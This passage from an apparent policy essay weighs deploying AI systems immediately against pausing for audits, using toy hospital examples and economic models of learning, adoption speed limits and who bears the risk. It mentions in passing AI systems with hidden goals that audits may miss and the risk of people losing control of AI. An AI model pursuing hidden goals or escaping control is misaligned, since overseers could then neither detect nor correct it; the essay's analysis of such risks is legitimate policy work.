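Deploying now can be better than auditing first even if the fallback is quite unreliable. If the hospital notices the flaw and removes the system in time with probability *r*, deploying now is worth 5 + 11*r*, which is more than the audit's 9 once *r* exceeds 0.36.

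But the example is unfavorable to the pause, because the pause uses up half of the system's useful life. If a hospital would otherwise use the system for two years, a 90-day pause uses up only about an eighth of that. The last column below spreads the same total benefit of 20 over eight quarters and assumes that a flaw becomes apparent after the first quarter of use.

| Choice | Value if the pause takes half the system's life | Value if it takes an eighth |
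|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, flaw can't be removed | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, audit catches 60% of flaws | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Wait, audit catches 90% | 7.6 | 14.4 |
| Wait, perfect audit | 9 | 15.8 |
| Deploy now, flaw shows and can be removed | 16 | 15.3 |

With the shorter pause, the audit has to catch only about 19% of flaws to be worth the wait. That seems achievable for weak safeguards, though perhaps not for hidden goals. The shorter pause also makes a perfect audit slightly better than the fallback. Both columns assume auditors never reject a sound system, so they slightly overstate the pause's benefit.

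### Flaws that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's dangers at the same rate no matter how many sectors use it. Fisher and Hanemann had already pointed out how much depends on this kind of assumption. Biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people can learn only by going ahead, there is a stronger case for going ahead at least a little.

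In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that the main objection to delaying AI is that delay can also postpone the discovery of harms. In his two-period model, wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 30 in each period. A planner who will never learn more should use it only if the probability of harm is below 33%. If one period of full use would reveal any harm, and the planner could then stop, trying AI is worthwhile at any probability below 50%, ignoring discounting.

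The table shows how Gans's planner should change the early pace of adoption when learning becomes possible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist would not.

| | Harm appears only in use | Laboratory tests can reveal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Irreversible, planner is an optimist | Slower | Slower |
| Irreversible, planner is a pessimist | Faster, if the evidence could change the decision | No change |

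For hospitals, the value of a delay depends largely on how widely they have to use a system before its flaws appear. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a middle course between deploying and waiting. It assumes that a company running a pilot pays a limited cost to learn how the technology works in its own organisation, and can still abandon it. A company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own use. A freeze on new uses could similarly let a few hospitals try a new function under supervision while the others wait for the results. A pilot in two clinics could reveal that the software cuts off long messages, but it would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

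A regulator often won't know whether people will learn more by using a system or by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning and find that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of use that changes as evidence comes in, gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. Companies can go more slowly than the cap allows if they know something that worries them. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy halfway through, as it might with some pauses announced in advance. A health regulator might let hospitals use a system for 5% of patients and raise the limit after each good set of results. The model doesn't allow a technology to be scaled back, so the argument for a cap is weaker where hospitals have a good fallback.

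### The harm that delay does

Delay can also do irreversible harm. A patient whom the system could have saved might die while a hospital waits three months for an audit. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where governments must weigh the unrecoverable money wasted by acting too early against the irreversible warming caused by acting too late.

At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-cancer trial, a programme that screened 100,000 women without AI during a 90-day delay would miss about 140 cancers that it would have found with AI. Doctors would catch some of them later, but not always in time. The trial tested a specialised system, and few uses of frontier models have such good evidence of benefit. Where that evidence exists, it should count against the pause. In the two-period example, raising the benefit from 10 to 13 per period makes deploying now better than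 waiting for the 90% audit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much broader version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. He calculates that if superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from an average of 40 years to 1,400, launching it would raise life expectancy even at a 96% risk of killing everyone. The calculation counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls such support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

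Bostrom's figures assume that AI could add 1,360 years to a person's life, which nobody expects of hospital software, so they are of little use in judging a 90-day check on it. Even so, he finds that a short pause is often worthwhile once a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and make rapid progress. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that basing the length of a delay on test results works better than fixing it in advance, because the system can launch early if the tests go well. If safety work makes hardly any progress, waiting usually just postpones the benefits.

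### When nobody knows the odds

The example assumed a 10% chance of a flaw, but no hospital knows that number for a new system. At 5%, the ranking reverses: deploying now would be worth 12.5 and waiting for the 90% audit would be worth 8.8. The two options are equal at about 8%, and experts probably could not reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance.

The case for a shorter pause depends less on the chance of a flaw. If the pause takes up an eighth of the system's life, waiting for the 90% audit is better whenever that chance is above about 2%. A regulator that is unsure of the risk therefore has a better case for a short pause than for a long one, as long as the audit is equally good. Regulators may be just as unsure how good the audit is, but they could estimate this by planting known flaws in test systems and counting how many the auditors find.

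How much a delay would reduce the most serious dangers is also unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the risk that people lose control of AI, using estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calculates that if a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, it would halve the monthly danger from a given AI model in 2.9 months, about the length of a 90-day pause, or in five months if the research were 57% as productive. Nobody has measured the true productivity. The laboratory would also have to stop serving customers during the research, so the hospitals would lose their AI anyway.

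### Who gains and who bears the risk

Gains and losses fall on different people, which a total doesn't show. Suppose the hospital in the two-period example bears only 50 of the 150 loss from a flaw, and patients bear the rest. For the hospital, deploying now is worth 15 and waiting for the 90% audit is worth 8.6, so it deploys. For everyone combined, waiting is better, at 7.6 versus 5 for deploying now.

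Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem across the economy. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt AI too early, and the sectors that should adopt last may even adopt first. A tax on early use could correct this if it were higher in sectors where more of the damage would fall on others. If a regulator can't set a different tax for each sector, it can bar the most dangerous ones from using AI until the risk is low enough. This is the closest thing in the model to a pause for critical sectors, and the regulator would still need some idea of which sectors could do the most harm.

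Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait. A regulator could let patients with no good alternative use an unaudited diagnostic system if they understood the risk and would bear it themselves. A bank wanting to connect an unaudited agent to its payment system would have a weaker claim, because a failure could also hurt other banks' customers, who never agreed to the risk.
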